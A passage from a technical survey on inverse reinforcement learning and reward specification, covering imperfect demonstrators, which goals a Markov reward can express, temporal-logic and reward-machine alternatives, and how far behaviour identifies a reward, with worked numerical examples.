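A learner that considered only small rewards, or only rewards that depend on the room, would not choose any of these. The worst cases show that relying on data alone is risky, but not that practical methods usually fail. Skalse and Abate mention a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong planner models caused large errors, but more accurate models reduced them.

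Near-even choices also cause trouble. If someone chooses one option 51% of the time and the learner mistakenly expects 49%, it gets the preference backwards. This error matters little if the preference is weak, but a great deal if the person has a strong preference and chooses very noisily.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Another approach assumes only a limit on how badly each person does, without a detailed model of how they plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner an upper limit ε on each demonstrator's loss compared with optimal behaviour. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

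Several people who plan imperfectly can together reveal more about their goals than any one of them does alone. Suppose a restaurant has three dishes, of which exactly one is worth 1 and the others nothing. One diner alternates between the first and second dishes, and another alternates between the first and third. The learner knows that each diner loses at most 0.5 per meal on average compared with the best choice. The second dish can't be the good one, because the diner who never orders it would then lose 1 per meal. The third is ruled out for the same reason. The first dish must therefore be the good one, even though neither diner always orders it.

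Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. The set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on new combinations of state and action and has a low enough limit. For example, if the earlier demonstrators used 20 combinations and the new one spends 40% of the time on others, a limit below 0.02 is enough when the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. They also prove that the learner can come close to the rewards that make the true best policy optimal if either a mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal or their mistakes are varied enough to rule out the alternatives. Maximum entropy methods and methods that use rankings of demonstrators can keep a fixed error in cases where this method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

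The limits must come from something other than behaviour, though, because the same behaviour could be excellent under one reward and terrible under another. If a limit is too low, the learner may exclude the true reward, and if it is too high, the learner excludes very little. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues, like Ng and Russell, need a further rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. Their method replaces a model of how people make mistakes with a number for how large the mistakes are. Someone who hires and trains demonstrators might reasonably estimate that number for a particular task, but estimating how far a person falls short of their own goals in life is harder.

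### What counts as an action

All of these methods begin with a list of states and the actions a person took in them. In *IRL in General Environments*, Cohen asks how a learner would get this list from raw observations, and how it would know what else the person could have done. For example, a camera records moving shapes, and the learner or its designer has to decide which movements were actions.

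Mistakes about what a person could do, or whether they chose to do it, lead to mistakes about their goals. If a person is locked in room A but the learner's model says they could leave, the learner will infer that they like A. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of an airline pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on the mental process that led to it. A program that labels actions in video has to label the blow as a choice or not without observing that process, and IRL cannot correct the label because it doesn't observe the process either. Records of clicks on a website avoid some of this difficulty, but they leave out most of what people do and care about.

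In practice the designer decides by choosing the sensors, the labels and the list of possible actions. That is reasonable for parking a car, where the controls are known and a simulator can supply the dynamics. Cohen thought the problem might jeopardise the whole approach for a system meant to learn human goals in general. Rohin Shah replied that researchers in his group did not expect to find people's one true utility function by running IRL. He also doubted that dividing an agent into goals, a model of the world and planning was the right way to understand it.

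## 2017 to 2023: which intentions a reward function can express

Every method described so far assumes that some reward function expresses what a person wants, even if nobody knows which one. In 2004 the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis: we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total reward, where the reward is a single number received at each step.

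The hypothesis is easy to defend if the goal is to follow a particular deterministic policy. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, the designer can give a reward of +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. But a designer who can write this reward already knows the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out. The hypothesis is harder to defend for goals that several policies would satisfy, and for goals that should keep their meaning in an environment the designer has not seen.

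### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel and colleagues imagine that Alice wants Bob, a learning agent, to do something. They separate what task Alice has in mind from whether a reward function can convey it to Bob in his environment. Alice might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies (some excellent, some tolerable, some to avoid), or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. Ranking trajectories lets her ask for the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty. If Alice named only the best policy, Bob would not know how she compares the others. In a grid with a goal and a fire, he could not tell from "reach the goal quickly" whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

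A reward function expresses a task in an environment if the values it gives policies from the start state, or the total rewards it gives trajectories, satisfy the task's requirements. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the strict requirement is that exactly those policies are optimal. Under a looser requirement, acceptable policies can differ in value, but each must have a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

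For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues proved that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward, meaning one that ignores earlier history, can express. (Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result for acceptable policies as if it held in every finite environment. This is too strong. In an environment with one state, paying 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for others expresses any such set.)

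Their main example has two states and two actions. For instance, suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, and either mops or vacuums on each visit. Its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. It starts in the kitchen, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| Kitchen | Hall | Value if mopping earns 1 and vacuuming 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mop | Mop | 10 |
| Mop | Vacuum | 5.26 |
| Vacuum | Mop | 4.74 |
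| Vacuum | Vacuum | 0 |

Suppose the owner accepts anything except vacuuming both rooms, and wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good. Mopping both rooms and mopping only the kitchen differ only in the hall, so mopping and vacuuming must earn the same reward there. The same argument applies to the kitchen. Any reward function that makes the three acceptable policies optimal therefore makes vacuuming both rooms optimal too. The reward in the table meets the looser requirement, because all three acceptable policies beat vacuuming both rooms.

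Even the looser requirement cannot be met if the owner wants the robot to use each method in exactly one room, so that both tools wear evenly. Under any Markov reward, the values of the two mixed policies add up to the same total as those of the two uniform ones (in the table, 5.26 + 4.74 = 10 + 0), so the mixed policies cannot both be better than both uniform ones. Abel and colleagues show that changing the dynamics or the discount factor would not help. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid raises a similar problem, because whether "left" is right in one square depends on what the agent does in the others.

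Alice can check in advance whether her task has this problem. A policy's value depends on the rewards only through the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, as with Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. In a known environment these numbers are fixed for each policy, so "this policy is better than that one" is a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming can find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities, or show that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the task description.

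To find a reward function for a set of acceptable policies, Alice needs to compare them only with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because any policy can be made optimal by improving it one state at a time, and a series of improvements that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through one of these neighbours. But finding the reward function becomes NP-hard if the rewards can take only a few fixed values, such as 0 and 1.

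Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures are not confined to contrived examples, but random sets are a poor guide to how often the tasks people care about are inexpressible.

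### The same reward in a different environment

A reward can also express an intention in one environment and not in another. Suppose an agent should avoid a hazard on its way to a goal, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −2 for hitting the hazard. A safe route is worth only 0.8 because it is longer. A short route meets the hazard with probability p and otherwise reaches the goal, so it is worth (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p. The agent takes the safe route when p = 0.10, because the short route is then worth 0.70, but it takes the short route when p = 0.05, because that route is then worth 0.85.

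If the designer meant "always take the safe route", the reward produces that behaviour only in the first case. If the designer meant the numbers to measure how bad the hazard is, the agent acts correctly in both cases. Its behaviour at p = 0.10 is the same under either intention, which is why inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence about the environment it was written for. A larger penalty is only a partial fix, because the penalty needed to keep the agent on the safe route rises as p falls. It must be above 3 at p = 0.05 and above 19 at p = 0.01. The designer could reward the agent directly for choosing the safe route, but that reward would be useless in a building with different routes.

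Abel and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, two environments have the same states and actions, but the actions have opposite effects, as when the electrician swapped the buttons. The task is to press a particular button in the first room and the other button in the second. Doing so takes the agent to the first room in one environment and to the second room in the other, so a reward on rooms can express the task in either environment but not in both. The proof covers only rewards on states. A reward for pressing the right buttons would work in both environments, but it would have to spell out the behaviour. If Alice has a finite list of possible environments, she can use the linear program to search for one reward that works in all of them.

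### Goals written in logic

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* gives a case where no penalty for touching a wall is large enough to produce the intended behaviour. The designer wants the agent to maximise its chance of reaching the goal without touching a wall. One action makes the agent bump a wall once and then reach the goal. The other leaves it stuck against a wall forever with probability p, and otherwise takes it to the goal without touching a wall. The second action is therefore right whenever p is below 1.

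Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the penalty for each step against a wall is r, and γ = 0.8. The total discounted penalty for being stuck forever is r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r. At p = 0.1, setting r above 0.16 produces the right choice. When p is 0.2 or more, the expected penalty for the second action is at least as large as for the certain bump, so raising r can't help. A designer who knew the layout could penalise the two walls differently, but would have to do this again for every new layout.

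Linear temporal logic (LTL) avoids the problem. Its formulas combine plain conditions with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and the agent maximises the probability that the formula comes true. Given the formula "no wall until the goal", the agent chooses the second action for every p below 1.

The disadvantage is that an agent may be unable to learn how to satisfy such a formula. Suppose the task is to stay in a good state forever. One action keeps the agent there with certainty, and another does so with probability 0.999999 at each step. Always taking the first action satisfies the formula with probability 1, but always taking the second satisfies it with probability 0, because the agent eventually leaves the state. No fixed number of trials is enough to tell such actions apart in every case, because the difference between their probabilities could always be smaller. With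 discounted rewards, a small enough error in the estimated dynamics causes only a small loss.

The paper's remedy, geometric LTL, gives each temporal operator a fixed chance of expiring at every step, so a condition that must "always" hold only has to hold until the operator expires. If that chance is 0.1, an action that leaves the good state once in a thousand steps satisfies the formula about 99% of the time, and small errors no longer matter much.

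But expiry also gives the agent a reason to hurry. Take the formula "no hazard until the goal", and suppose the safe route is ten steps longer than a short route that risks the hazard. If the formula has a 2% chance of expiring at each step, it has an 82% chance of lasting through the extra steps, so the agent takes the short route whenever that route's risk is below about 18%. With a 0.1% chance of expiry per step, the threshold is about 1%. Under plain LTL, the agent would take the safe route if the short one carried any risk at all. The designer therefore still needs some idea of the environment to choose the expiry rate, though a rough one may be enough.

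The formulas also make the planning problem larger, because the agent has to remember how much of the task it has done. In one test on a grid of 25 squares, the agent had to reach a red square without touching blue, and then reach a green one. The combined MDP had 98 states. The agent walked around a blue barrier to reach red, then straight through it to reach green. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) tested agents on LTL instructions that were new to them, without retraining.

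### Which preferences fit a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They start with preferences over histories of observations and actions, or over gambles between histories, without reference to any environment. One policy is better than another if, from some time on, the histories it produces are always preferable. They proved that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences exactly when five axioms hold:

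1. Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same if each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
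5. Temporal γ-indifference: for any step of experience t and any prospects A and B,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

Here t·A means that t happens and then A, the fractions are probabilities, and ∼ means "equally good". The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a utility for each complete history. The change in utility at the latest step can therefore always be used as a reward, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence by requiring that putting the same step t before two prospects multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. The utility u of a history h then satisfies u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), much like the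 Bellman equation.

The axioms help explain the earlier failures. The owner who wants each cleaning method used in exactly one room prefers vacuuming the hall if the robot has mopped the kitchen, and mopping the hall if it has vacuumed the kitchen. The earlier step reverses the owner's preference, but the fifth axiom allows an earlier step only to weaken a preference or remove it. "Always take the safe route if the short one has any chance of a hazard" breaks continuity, because no chance of a hazard, however small, makes the two routes equally good. Under the reward used above, they are equally good at p = 1/15.

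Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while speeding on at most half of all days. Never speeding earns 6 a day, and always speeding earns 10 but exceeds the limit, so the firm prefers never speeding. Now suppose the taxi stays in the garage on half of all days, chosen by coin toss. Speeding on the remaining days is within the limit and earns 5 a day on average, while never speeding earns 3, so the firm now prefers speeding.

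Someone who has no view about how to compare two values, such as justice and mercy, violates completeness. Having no view is different from thinking the values equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore warns that accepting the reward hypothesis already excludes some goals.

Whether these results count against the hypothesis depends on whether reasonable goals can break the axioms. People's choices often break them, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can pursue a consistent goal inconsistently. That reply is fair for mistakes, but the taxi firm is not making one, since real laws and budgets often set limits of this kind.

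### Risk, competing aims and what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three common types of goal. They count a goal as expressible only if some reward function ranks all policies correctly. They argue that getting the best policy right is not enough, because training in a complex environment seldom finds it and the agent ends up with another.

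The first type is caution. Many people would prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this with a utility that rises ever more slowly. If utility is the square root of total reward, for example, the first unit is worth 1 and the second only about 0.41. A Markov reward cannot make this adjustment because it does not depend on how much reward the agent already has. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, any two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories in the same order have the same totals, up to a positive multiple and a constant. A suitable reward may exist in an environment where many trajectories are impossible, but the designer has to know that environment in detail to write it.

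For goals that combine several rewards, they prove that a single reward can reproduce the goal's ranking of policies only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose a delivery robot serves two flats and should maximise the reward of whichever flat gets less. Its policies give the flats rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). The (4, 4) policy is best, but for any positive weights, one of the other two has a higher weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward also cannot express strict priorities among the rewards or minimum standards for them.

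The last type, which Skalse and Abate call modal, concerns what the agent could do. An example is "always be able to return to the start". If the agent starts in room A, entering room B should be penalised when the door locks behind it, but not when the door opens from both sides. They prove that an ordinary reward can express any such task in a given environment, but that no single reward does so in every environment unless the task does not depend on the dynamics. LTL does not help either, because its formulas describe only what happens. Skalse and Abate instead let the reward take the dynamics as an input, R(s, a, T). This expresses the goal, but the reward can no longer be written down without mentioning the environment.

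### Whether memory or more rewards would help

One could reply that the state or the reward was too simple. If the cleaning robot's state records which method it used last, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each change of method. The two mixed policies then have a value of 9 and the two uniform ones a value of 0, so a reward function can now express the task.

Many everyday goals need this kind of memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of serving food only after washing one's hands and not getting them dirty again in between. Recording whole histories soon becomes impractical, since ten choices between two actions already produce 1,024 possible histories. A reward machine is more compact. It has a finite number of memory states, moves between them when certain events happen, and gives rewards accordingly. As *Reinforcement Learning with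 Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, this turns a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one, so ordinary learning algorithms work again.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the event labels to preserve everything in the history that affects the reward. A standard reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot express "put down as many boxes as you picked up" when the number of boxes has no upper limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a richer language that can express such tasks.

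Some goals can't be expressed by a reward function, even with unlimited memory. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) give the example of making an event happen with probability at least one half, with no preference for a higher probability. Any reward for histories in which the event happens also favours making it more likely. A reward function can't express the taxi firm's limit for the same reason, because the limit applies to the average over many days, not to any one history.

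Several rewards with thresholds can express limits of this kind. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, accepts a policy if its expected total for each reward meets that reward's threshold. For the cleaning robot, two rewards are enough: +1 for mopping, with a minimum total of 2, and −1 for mopping, with a minimum total of −8. Together they require a mopping total between 2 and 8, which only the mixed policies satisfy. Miura proves that this method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy takes every action in every state exactly as often as an unacceptable one.

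The method may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and it can fail when policies are random. A robot that tosses a coin in each room to choose its method has an average mopping total of 5 and passes both thresholds, although half the time it uses the same method twice in a row. A reward for changing methods gives this robot an average of 4.5, compared with 9 for a robot that changes every time. For this task, that single reward, which requires a little memory, works better than two rewards without memory.

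Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives and found none that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. Reward machines and LTL can each express rankings of policies that the other cannot. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive because they cannot state conditions on infinite sequences, but it compares the conditions they can state rather than the rankings they can express. An LTL formula can state such conditions, but it is either true or false of each trajectory, so in an environment without chance it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order, whereas a reward machine can.

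The form of the reward also matters for inferring goals, since most reward-learning methods fit a single Markov reward. Suppose an observer watches the owner clean the two rooms herself. In some weeks she mops the kitchen and vacuums the hall, and in others she does the reverse. She uses each method half the time in each room, so an observer who assumes a Markov reward and softmax choices concludes that she has no preference between them in either room. A robot that acted on this conclusion might vacuum both rooms every week, which she never does.

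## 2021 to 2026: exactly which rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose an observer makes no mistakes of this kind. The person has an ordinary Markov reward and chooses by the softmax rule, and the observer knows the environment, γ, λ and the exact policy. Many rewards still fit that policy, and Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which ones.

### One free number per state

The derivation needs only the softmax formula. When the entropy bonus is included, the value of a state is V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), so the formula becomes π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s). But Q(s,a) is also the immediate reward f(s,a) plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives

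$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

where v is the person's value function V. The observer knows everything on the right except v.

Behaviour does not determine v, because every choice of v gives a reward that fits the behaviour. If we pick one number for each state as v and compute f from the formula, these numbers satisfy the equation for the values under f, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the numbers are the true values under f, and a person with the reward f behaves exactly as observed.

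Suppose that in the two rooms, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the person moves with probability 0.8 when in A and stays with probability 0.9 when in B.

| Room and action | Probability | Reward if v = 0 in both rooms | Reward if v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| A, move | 0.8 | −0.223 | −2.223 |
| B, stay | 0.9 | −0.105 | 1.895 |
| B, move | 0.1 | −2.303 | 1.697 |

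Under the first reward, the person in A prefers moving to staying and doesn't care where the move leads, since both rooms have a value of zero. Under the second, the person dislikes leaving A but usually leaves anyway, because B is so much better. Both rewards produce the same behaviour, so an observer cannot find out by watching for longer whether the person enjoys the move or puts up with it.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward on states and actions has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the last probability in each state follows from the others. That leaves n free numbers, one per state. In the two rooms, the observer has two probabilities from which to work out four rewards. (If λ is unknown too, the overall scale of the reward is also free.)

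The terms in v are potential shaping, averaged over the next states, with Φ = −v. The theorem therefore adds the converse that was missing in 1999, that shaping is the only ambiguity for a noisily optimal person and a reward on states and actions. In the earlier example, where the person moved from A 62% of the time and stayed in B 62% of the time, the reward "0 in A, 1 in B" fits the behaviour with v(A) ≈ 1.95 and v(B) ≈ 2.95, and every other pair of values for v also gives a reward that fits.

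The list shrinks if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the room. In the 62% example, this leaves "0 in A, 1 in B" plus any constant. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, no such reward fits. The choices in A would require B to be worth 2.77 more than A, and the choices in B would require 4.39 more, so this person must care about the actions as well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the general condition. Behaviour determines a reward on states up to a constant if the only functions v whose expected value at the next state is the same for every action, in each state, are constant. The cleaning robot that alternates between kitchen and hall does not meet this condition. Its actions do not affect where it goes, so nothing it does could show which room it prefers.

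### What different kinds of evidence reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) carried out the same kind of analysis for other sources of evidence and for rewards that depend on the next state. They treat a source of evidence as a function that takes the true reward and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data. If the function returns the same thing for two rewards, no amount of that evidence can distinguish them. They also treat a use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy, as a function of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if any two rewards that produce the same evidence also produce the same result.

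Once rewards can depend on the next state, successor redistribution adds to the ambiguity. It replaces R₁ with any R₂ that has the same average for every state and action:

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s')$$

For example, with the door that opens four times in five, a reward of 2 for each success and −4 for each failure is equivalent to a reward of 1 for each success. The definition also allows any change to the reward for a transition that cannot happen. The table lists what each source of evidence leaves undetermined, assuming the observer knows the amount of noise.

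| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The value of every action, Q(s,a) | Successor redistribution |
| A noisily optimal policy | Successor redistribution and potential shaping |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable transitions |
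| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes of scale and to impossible transitions, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zeros at zero |

The second row holds for the softmax rule with or without the future entropy bonus. The first two rows also illustrate a general pattern, that anything computed from a source of evidence is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the source. For example, action values determine the noisy policy, so the policy cannot reveal more about the reward than they do.

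An optimal policy reveals much less about the reward than a noisy policy does. One can construct a reward that fits an optimal policy by choosing any value for each state, giving the optimal actions exactly the reward needed to produce those values, and giving every other action less than it would need to reach them. If the person always goes to B and stays there, for example, both values can be zero, with a reward of 0 for those two actions and −0.001 or −1,000 for each of the others. The noisy person's probabilities, by contrast, fix the gap between action values at about 1.39 in A and 2.20 in B.

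An observer usually sees trajectories rather than a policy. This makes little difference if the person is noisy, because they eventually try everything within reach. An optimal person may never visit some states, and the reward there is almost unconstrained. But if someone starts in B and never leaves, A can contain a treasure only if the penalty for going through the door is large enough to make the trip not worthwhile.

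Comparisons can reveal the most, and noisy ones reveal more than noiseless ones. In the usual model of noisy comparisons, a person who sees two trajectories with total rewards G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\beta G_2)}{\exp(\beta G_1)+\exp(\beta G_2)}$$

Suppose β = 1 and the first trajectory is worth 0. The person chooses the second 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2. Someone who never made mistakes would choose it every time in both cases, so their choices would reveal only which trajectory is better. When the fragments can be of any length, one of them can be empty, with a total of zero. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment then gives the reward for that step directly, which is why the reward for every possible step is determined in the fourth row. With whole trajectories, the observer learns only differences between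 totals, so some shaping goes undetected.

This advantage depends entirely on the form of the noise. Someone who presses the wrong key 5% of the time, whatever is at stake, reveals nothing about how strong their preferences are. An observer who assumes softmax noise will conclude that every difference in reward is about 2.9. The result also requires repeating each comparison enough times to measure the probability of each choice exactly, and few people would agree to judge the same two clips hundreds of times.

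Exact totals for whole trajectories can't detect some shaping, and action values can't detect successor redistribution. Each detects what the other misses, so having both narrows down the reward further than either alone. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave much the same ambiguity as long as the environment stays the same.

### Why the ambiguity is often harmless

All of these sources except noiseless comparisons are sufficient if the aim is just to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Suppose a game ends after one choice, between a sure prize worth 5 and a coin toss for a prize worth 8 or nothing. Comparing the outcomes shows that the large prize is better than the small one and that both are better than nothing. The comparisons would be the same if the large prize were worth 20. But the coin toss averages 4 in the first case and 10 in the second, so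 the best choice changes from the sure prize to the coin toss. Asking people to compare gambles as well as outcomes solves this problem, because it determines the reward except for its scale, the rewards of unreachable transitions, and the same limited shaping as in the fifth row.

Noisy behaviour is also enough to rank all policies correctly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that log π(a|s) can replace the reward, which is the case v = 0 with λ = 1. Every policy's value then differs from its true value by the same amount, so the differences in value between policies are correct.

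In the two rooms, the person can start in B and stay there forever, or go from B to A and stay there. These policies are worth −0.21 and −3.91 under the reward with v = 0, and 3.79 and 0.09 under the reward with v(B) = 4. The difference is 3.70 in both cases, and it would be the same under any other reward on the list. We can therefore calculate how much worse a proposed policy is for this person without knowing which of these rewards is theirs.

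The same reasoning covers some changes to the available actions. If a website removes an option, or a hospital restricts the treatments doctors may choose, every reward on the list predicts the same new behaviour, provided the remaining actions still lead to the same states with the same probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the result generally fails if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. In the example, a person who stopped caring about the future would leave A 80% of the time under the first reward and 35% of the time under the second.

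### Tasks with a deadline

A deadline has this effect without any change in the person. Suppose the observer knows the deadline, and the task has no value after it. At the last step there is then no future to consider, so the choice reveals how the immediate rewards compare. Someone with the first reward leaves A 80% of the time at every step. Someone with the second leaves about 80% of the time at first, but 77% at the second-to-last step and 35% at the last, so the observer can tell the two rewards apart.

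In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when such behaviour determines the whole reward, up to a constant added everywhere. They assume that the reward does not change over time and that taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. In that case, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The observer can therefore always learn the difference in total reward between any two trajectories with the same start.

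The totals determine the individual rewards only if the trajectories are varied enough. This condition can be expressed using a graph with one point for each state-action pair and an arrow from one point to another if the second can directly follow the first. Kim and colleagues prove that if every point can be reached from every other by following arrows, the reward is determined, given a long enough deadline, exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop in the graph. An equivalent condition is that, for some number of steps T₀, every point can be reached from a possible first point in exactly T₀ steps. A deadline of at least 2T₀ steps after the first decision is long enough.

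A chessboard shows what goes wrong otherwise. If a piece must move to a neighbouring square each turn, it alternates between white and black, so every loop has an even length. Adding 1 to the reward on every white square doesn't change the piece's behaviour, because the starting square and the length of the game already determine when it will be on white. If the piece can stay still on even one square, that creates a loop of length 1 and removes the problem. In the two rooms, the person can stay in place and T₀ is 2, so a task with five decisions is long enough.

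A neuroscientist who wants to infer how a mouse weighs cheese against traps should therefore build a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is. Checking the condition takes time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph. If some points cannot be reached from others, being able to reach every point from the start in the same number of steps is still sufficient, but no longer necessary.

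When outcomes are random, behaviour may not reveal even the totals. If the next state is completely random whatever the person does, someone who loves one particular state behaves just like someone who is indifferent, because neither can affect which state comes next. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes under two conditions. First, there must be a time before the deadline at which every state is possible. Second, with N states, there must be N sequences of actions whose lists of expected time spent in each state are linearly independent.

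The observer must also know what the person believes each final state is worth. Suppose the person with the second reward also believes that finishing in B is worth 4 and finishing in A is worth nothing. That person leaves A 80% of the time at every step, including the last, exactly like the person with the first reward. Final values are much easier to know in a game with a final score than in a working day, because the results of a working day continue to affect people afterwards.

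If the reward can change over time, a deadline does not help identify it, because one number remains free for each state at each step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025), Shehab, Tercan and Ozay choose among these rewards by assuming that the true one changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, keeps one reward for as long as it fits the behaviour, and then starts another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. They also consider rewards built from as few features as possible, which are harder to compute exactly. Both assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, but they cannot be confirmed from the behaviour alone.

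### How economists choose one reward

Economists reached much the same conclusions earlier. John Rust's model of bus engine replacement, which belongs to a family called dynamic discrete choice, adds a hidden random amount to each action's reward. These amounts are independent and drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Kang proves that, with the right scale and average for these amounts, this model and the one with an entropy bonus give the same action values and the same policy.

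No record of states and actions can therefore show whether a person chooses partly at random or responds to circumstances the observer cannot see. How best to help the person depends on which explanation is true. In Rust's model, Harold Zurcher makes no mistakes. If he keeps an engine he would usually replace, he has a reason, so a program that "corrected" the decision would make things worse for him.

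In 2002 the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that choices in these models leave the reward undetermined, in essentially the way that Cao and colleagues later described for the entropy version. Their remedy was to fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action, usually at zero. With λ = 1 and an anchor action a₀ in each state, the values must then satisfy

$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s')$$

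This equation has exactly one solution and contains only quantities the observer knows. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives all the other rewards.

Other rules also select a single reward. One requires the rewards in each state to add up to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues cover all such rules at once by fixing the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Here are three choices for the person who leaves A 80% of the time and stays in B 90% of the time:

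| Rule | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 2.89 | 0 | −3.70 |
| Moving is worth 0 | −0.69 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Rewards in each room add up to 0 | −0.62 | 0.62 | 1.03 | −1.03 |

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because, for any softmax behaviour, some reward that satisfies the anchor fits it. This is right for predictions in the same environment, where the three rows are interchangeable. But the anchor matters a lot if someone reads the numbers as facts about the person, because staying in B is worth nothing in the first row and is the best option available in the second.

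An anchor is therefore most convincing when there is outside evidence for it. It may be reasonable to assume that a customer who leaves a shop without buying anything gets an immediate reward of zero. Kang uses engine replacement as the anchor in Rust's example and treats the price of a new engine as known, though van der Laan and colleagues describe the replacement cost as one of the quantities economists usually estimate. If researchers can observe what people gain from some actions, they can use those figures as the reference rewards instead of zeros.

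### Estimating a reward from limited data

Real observers have to estimate the policy, and the formula is sensitive to errors about rare actions because it contains log π. When λ = 1, estimating a probability as 79% instead of 80% changes the inferred reward by about 0.01, while estimating 1% instead of 2% changes it by 0.69. If an action never appears in the record, its estimated reward is minus infinity.

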